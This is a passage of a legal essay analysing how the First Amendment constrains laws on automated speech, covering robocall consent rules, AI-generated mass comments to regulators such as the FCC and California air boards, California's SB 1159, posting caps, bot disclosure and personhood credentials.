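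Exempting political calls from the consent requirement would create a constitutional problem much like the one in *Barr*. A church or charity that still needed consent could argue that the government was favoring political speech over religious or charitable appeals. If a court followed *Barr*, it would probably strike down the new exception and leave the ban in force. The existing exception for landlines is easier to defend because it covers noncommercial callers generally.

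### Text messages, email and AI agents

The TCPA restricts written messages much less. The Ninth Circuit held in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) that an ordinary text message does not use an artificial "voice," because a voice is something people hear. The act also restricts automatic dialing systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that rule to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text people on a list instead. Kramer could therefore have sent registered Democrats thousands of personalized, AI-written texts without needing their consent under the TCPA, although his false claim about voting might still have broken other laws.

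Congress could require consent for automated texts. A text intrudes much as a call does, because the phone buzzes, but the intrusion is briefer and the recipient can block the number. A court would probably still uphold the rule as long as it applied to all subjects and left people free to send texts by hand.

Email is a harder case because it arrives silently and filters catch much of what people do not want. The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers only commercial email and does not require consent in advance. Senders must stop when a recipient asks and may not disguise where a message came from.

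On three occasions, Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 10,000 junk emails to AOL customers within a day while hiding their origin. In 2008 the Virginia Supreme Court overturned his convictions because the state's law banned false routing information in all unsolicited bulk email, not just advertising. The judges observed that the law would have made it a crime to email the *Federalist Papers* anonymously.

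An email rule modeled on *Rowan* would be safer. It could let people order a sender to stop all automated messages, including political ones, without any official examining what the messages said. The rule should depend on how someone sends the messages, because recipients usually cannot tell whether AI wrote them. A sender could evade an order by taking a new name, so the rule would work only if senders had to identify themselves. The Virginia case shows how risky that requirement is for political speech.

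AI agents that phone strangers on someone's behalf raise the opposite problem, because the TCPA may cover too much. Suppose a woman with a burst pipe tells her agent to call ten plumbers. The ban on artificial voices covers cellphones, which many plumbers use for work, but generally not ordinary business landlines. Since 1992 the FCC has treated people who knowingly give out a number as having agreed to calls there, unless they say otherwise. This would probably protect the woman if the plumbers had advertised their numbers, but after *McLaughlin* a judge could read "consent" more narrowly. The act has no minimum number of calls, so a single helpful call can violate it, as each of Kramer's did.

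The ban is hardest to justify when the caller has no other voice. A person who cannot speak may use a synthesizer to phone a friend, and the act, read literally, requires the friend's consent first. In 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities. If it never adopts one, a court could hold the ban unconstitutional as applied to them, since it would leave them no comparable way to talk by phone.

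The consent principle does not apply to posts addressed to the public at large. A bot that replies to strangers on a social network sends each of them something like a letter, and they can reasonably ask for a way to block it. But an automated post in an open forum has no particular recipient, so no one person can refuse it for everyone else. A law against flooding open forums would have to limit how much each sender may post.

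## Mass-generated comments to government agencies

Government officials often have to deal with automated letters, while people can ignore automated posts on a social network. Before a federal agency adopts a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone interested and respond to the significant ones. State and local bodies hold similar comment periods. Someone who sends enough comments can use up the staff's time and make a small group look like a large one, whatever the comments say. If the government may ever limit speech because of its volume, the case for doing so is strongest for mass comments to agencies.

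### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. The agency received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Most of the fake comments came from two sources. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that a college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million. Unlike the industry group, the student wanted to keep the net neutrality rules.

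The broadband companies had hired "lead generators," marketing firms that collect people's names and contact details. The attorney general found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

None of this required a language model. The fake comments probably did not change the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favored repeal.

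### Gas appliances in California

Comments are more likely to matter to a local board that usually receives few. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California, considered putting fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and setting sales targets for electric ones. Its board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it got more than 20,000 against this proposal, which it rejected seven to five.

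A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The figure of 20,000 is well supported, since the district's staff and CiviClick's chief executive both gave it, but the other claims about the campaign are less certain.

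One claim is that AI wrote the letters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick sells AI tools that personalize messages, but that its chief executive denies using them in this campaign.

It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to take part. The district contacted 172 of them and heard back from five, three of whom knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were typical, a sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of the letters being unauthorized. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so it could have found 20,000 willing senders if about 4 percent agreed. But Takemura reports that several messages came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

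Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. The result would have been different if two members had switched sides. However, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court.

A much smaller campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were deciding whether to delay a rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for at least 85 letters sent by a software company that uses AI, according to Green (2026), *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. Ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not sent the comments submitted under their names. The agency's staff recommended a one-year delay. Any plausible limit on the number of comments would be too high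 to stop 85 letters, although that is a large number for a local agency.

*How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes a similar campaign that backfired in Forsyth County. Commissioners there received between 1,000 and 1,500 emails, by one commissioner's count, supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. When two commissioners wrote back, their constituents said they had not sent anything. Williams denied that the emails were fake. Its representative said the senders had opted in to messages about energy infrastructure generally, but he would not confirm that every sender had agreed to the specific message. The board then voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety concerns about the pipeline.

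### The cost of writing and reading

If the 20,000 comments in Southern California averaged 200 words, they would total 4 million words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 278 hours to read them all, or almost seven 40-hour weeks, not counting time to take notes or check claims. At $50 an hour, the reading would cost about $13,900.

To write the same comments, a language model would generate about 5.3 million tokens (words or parts of words). Prices vary widely between models, but at $10 per million tokens the comments would cost about $53.

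A sender who uses AI to write comments still needs names to put on them. At the 2017 price of 49 cents each, 20,000 names would cost about $9,800, far more than writing the comments. AI has not made it much cheaper to find 20,000 people who hold an opinion, so a campaign that wants a large number of names still has a reason to invent them or use real people's names without permission.

AI makes it easy to word every letter differently. Agency staff can set aside 20,000 copies of a form letter after reading one, because ordinary software can match identical text, but that software cannot easily match letters that make the same point in different words.

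Agencies can also use language models to process comments. PNNL, a U.S. Energy Department laboratory, has tested software that finds the separate comments in each letter, sorts them by topic and writes summaries that refer back to the originals. The software took about five minutes to pick out the comments in 250 letters. At that rate, 20,000 letters would take less than seven hours.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). This creates a legal risk because agencies must give reasons for their decisions, and nobody can fully explain how such a system classifies a comment. A court would probably care most about whether the software had missed an important objection. An agency can reduce that risk by having people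 check a sample of the original comments, including some that the software marked as repetitive.

### What an agency may ignore

The First Amendment does not require an agency to read any of these comments. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), Minnesota law required public colleges to discuss policy with their faculty, but only with the union's representatives if the faculty had a union. Instructors outside the union sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the rights to speak and petition do not oblige officials to listen. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that government would "likely grind to a halt" if the Constitution dictated whose voices it had to hear.

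An agency's duty to consider comments comes from statutes, and the federal statute does not treat comments as votes. If 20,000 people make the same argument about the price of a water heater, the agency has one argument to answer. It can group similar letters without denying the senders any legal right.

Agencies may also limit how many comments each person submits, as city councils limit each speaker to a few minutes. Once an agency has opened a comment process to the public, its limits generally have to be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. A limit of one submission per person would meet that standard, and people could amend their submissions until the deadline. Short word limits are less sensible because they would exclude an engineer's 40 pages of test results sooner than a form letter.

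Requiring proof of identity is harder to justify because some people have good reason to comment anonymously, such as an employee describing her own company's pollution. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Washington State could generally disclose the names of people who signed a petition to put a law to a public vote. But those signatures had legal effect, since enough of them forced the vote. The value of a comment usually depends on its argument, which can be judged without knowing who wrote it.

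An agency could resolve much of this by considering the arguments in anonymous comments but counting only people whose identity it had confirmed when it wanted to know how many residents were opposed. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal that could confirm identities. The district could also check a larger sample. At the reply rate it got, writing to about 3,400 people would bring roughly 100 answers, enough to estimate the share of unauthorized letters to within about ten percentage points if the people who answered were typical.

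Some agencies are instead considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This would be a mistake, because a resident who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to explain a real problem, and an AI-written letter may point out a real error in the agency's calculations. A federal agency that threw away such a letter unread would risk having a court overturn the resulting rule.

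### California's SB 1159

California's SB 1159, signed on September 30, 2026, mostly avoids that mistake. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), does not count AI systems as "persons" with a right to take part under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. People may still use AI to participate, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person." A separate section forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a natural person has contacted an agency.

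A legislative committee proposed the allowance for AI users and the ban on fakes in June. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition had objected that officials might dismiss a real person as a machine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) also notes that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so it was unclear what the original bill would have changed.

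The ban on fake comments should survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Alvarez*, the stolen-valor case, even the justices who gave lies the most protection accepted laws against lying to federal officials and against impersonating them. A forged letter deceives an official, and if it uses a real person's name, it also falsely attributes a view to that person.

The ban's main weakness is that it applies only to AI. If CiviClick is telling the truth about its methods, the ban would not cover its campaign in Southern California even if every name was forged. Another new law, AB 1736, avoids this weakness. According to the California State Assembly (2026), it prohibits companies that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or using people's names without permission, whether or not they use AI. But its rule about names covers messages to state officials, so it may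 not cover messages to a regional air board.

The volume condition is vaguer. The First Amendment Coalition worries about reporters who use AI to send the same records request to agencies across the state. A judge might decide that this is not ordinary participation, although the reporter is doing nothing dishonest. The vagueness matters less than it would in a criminal law, because the state is limiting access to its own procedures, and under *Knight* it did not have to offer a hearing. The condition would also miss campaigns like CiviClick's, in which each letter carries a different person's name.

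SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI using the detection tools that the AI Transparency Act requires. Those tools detect AI-generated images, audio and video, so they might expose a fake witness at a video hearing, but they cannot check the text of an emailed letter. The agency needs to know whether the person named on the letter approved it, and even a reliable test for AI text would not show that.

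In Britain, the volume of comments is a problem even when none are forged. A service called Objector scans planning applications, ranks possible grounds for objecting, and writes letters and speeches for residents. A couple in Kent designed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building into a mosque. Its users are real people with a right to object, and saving time with software does not make them frauds. Planning offices can respond by grouping the objections, judging their legal merit and, if necessary, hiring more staff.

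### A general limit on volume

A legislature that wants to limit automated speech on the open internet cannot rely on *Knight*, because that speech is addressed to the public, not the government. The consent rule for robocalls does not apply to public posts either, so the legislature would need to justify a limit on quantity itself.

The main obstacle is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped how much people could give to candidates and limited spending on their own messages about a candidate to $1,000 a year. The Supreme Court upheld the contribution limits as a protection against corruption but struck down the limits on independent spending, reasoning that they reduce the number of issues people discuss, how deeply they explore them and how many others they reach. The government had argued that its caps would help equalize citizens' influence over elections.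 The Court answered that restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment."

A state might cap automated posts at 100 a day for each person. Because the cap would apply to every subject, it would be easier to call content-neutral than a cap on election spending, so intermediate scrutiny is the likelier test. But a state could not count on it, because *Buckley* distinguished spending limits from ordinary time, place and manner rules on the ground that the limits directly restricted the amount of political speech, and a judge could say the same about the cap on posts.

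The state's stated purpose would matter a great deal. According to SB 1159's findings, automated comments would "drown out genuine human participation." This concern is sensible in a government's own proceedings, but as a reason for a general cap it sounds much like the purpose that *Buckley* rejected, and like Texas's goal of balancing opinions, which the Supreme Court refused to accept as a justification in *Moody*. Wu's concern that flooding buries dissidents under other speech is open to the same objection when the government acts on it by restricting private speakers.

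Keeping a website usable would be a safer purpose. In *Members of the City Council of Los Angeles v. Taxpayers for Vincent* (1984), the Court let Los Angeles ban posting signs on public property, including a candidate's signs on utility poles. The city did not have to show that any particular sign did harm, because the signs together created the clutter. Automated posts can clutter a forum similarly. But the city was protecting its own poles, and a website's owner can already remove clutter without the state's help.

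Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state defending a cap on posts would have to show that spam filters and limits set by the platforms were not enough. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The law was content-neutral, but the state had not seriously tried less restrictive measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors.

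The cap would also restrict useful automated accounts, such as those that report every small earthquake or late bus, which may post hundreds of times a day. If the legislature exempted emergency and transit information, the law would depend on what posts were about, and strict scrutiny would probably apply. The legislature could avoid needing an exemption by capping only replies to strangers, since these accounts mostly post to their followers.

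### Friction

Some scholars would slow speech down without limiting its amount. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023), the law professor Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch, who directs the Dangerous Speech Project, argue that governments can require platforms to add friction, such as a delay or a prompt before a user shares something. They say courts should treat these rules like limits on noise or the timing of parades because the rules do not depend on what anyone says.

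Making messages harder to send can reduce their number. In 2020 WhatsApp stopped letting users send a frequently forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and it soon reported a 70 percent drop in such messages. The company adopted the limit voluntarily, and the figure does not measure how many of the lost messages were false, useful or funny.

A short, uniform delay is more likely to survive a court challenge than a cap. It lets people say as much as they like and leaves platforms free to choose which posts to carry, the choice *Moody* protects. Delay can still seriously burden speakers when timing matters, such as protesters warning each other about a blocked road, so a legislature would do better to require a pause of seconds than one of minutes.

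Requiring accounts to wait 30 seconds between posts would do little to limit automated posting. A person who posts 20 times a day would lose at most ten minutes, but an automated account could still post 2,880 times a day, and 100 such accounts could post 288,000 times. The rule would work only if it also limited how many accounts one person could run, and enforcing that limit requires some way to tell people apart.

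### Bot disclosure

California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019. The law forbids using a bot to communicate with people online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence a vote in an election. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not violate it.

The law would not have applied to the comments in Southern California, because a regulator's board meeting is not an election and the emails were not meant to sell anything. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person. This definition may exclude a campaign in which a consultant approves each batch.

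The law's narrow scope makes it easier to defend constitutionally. States have more room to regulate deceptive sales pitches, and because the law requires intent to deceive, it protects people who run joke accounts. The election provision is harder to defend because courts in California and Minnesota have applied strict scrutiny to laws against political deception. No court appears to have decided whether the law is constitutional.

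A broader law would threaten human speakers too. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo point out that someone has to decide whether a suspicious account is a bot. A person wrongly accused by officials or a platform may have to reveal her identity to prove she is human. Some bots are also artworks that depend on the audience not being sure whether they are bots. Lamo and Calo warn against a general duty to disclose and would limit disclosure rules to particular contexts where deception does identifiable harm.

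Disclosure would not reduce volume either. The air board's staff would still need 278 hours to read 20,000 honestly labeled comments. Labels help only if the reader can filter by them. Filtering works on a social network but works poorly in a docket, where the agency has to consider the substance of the comments.

### Proof that a sender is human

A state could require all account holders to prove they are human. The simplest method is to check a government identity document, which is also the method that most threatens anonymous speech. In *McIntyre*, a case about unsigned leaflets on a school tax, the Supreme Court reasoned that anonymity protected unpopular speakers from retaliation and let readers judge an argument without knowing who made it. Ohio argued that it needed names to deter fraud, but it already had laws that directly punished election falsehoods.

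*Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is an even closer precedent. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor's office and get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. The permit was free and routinely issued, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down as applied to religious and political speech, partly because it found it offensive that people should need the government's permission to talk to their neighbors.

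A state defending a proof-of-humanity requirement would cite *Paxton*, which upheld Texas's age checks under intermediate scrutiny. The majority reasoned that the power to restrict access by age includes the power to use ordinary means of checking age. That reasoning does not easily extend to proof of humanity. Minors had no right to the material in *Paxton*, whereas a person who posts through a bot is usually exercising his own right to speak. The requirement would also apply to all political discussion, which is much further from the state's traditional authority than pornography is.

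Technology could reduce the conflict with *McIntyre*. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a digital credential that an issuer, such as a government office, gives to an applicant after checking that she is a real person who has not already received one. When she joins a website, her device proves mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site sees only a pseudonym, which stays the same on that site and differs on every other. The site can therefore limit her to one account without learning her name, and the issuer cannot see which sites she visits.

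A law requiring such a credential for all online speech would still be a permit requirement, and it would shut out people who distrust the issuer or lack the documents to apply. A voluntary credential on an agency's comment portal would be much easier to defend. The agency could count credentialed comments as coming from individuals and still consider the arguments in anonymous ones, so nobody would need permission to speak.

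However, a credential proves only that a person exists, not that she wrote or read the comment. In 2017, lead generators were paid to supply names. If a portal required credentials, a campaign could instead pay people to lend theirs. This would cost more than forging a list of names, and each person could lend a credential only once per docket.
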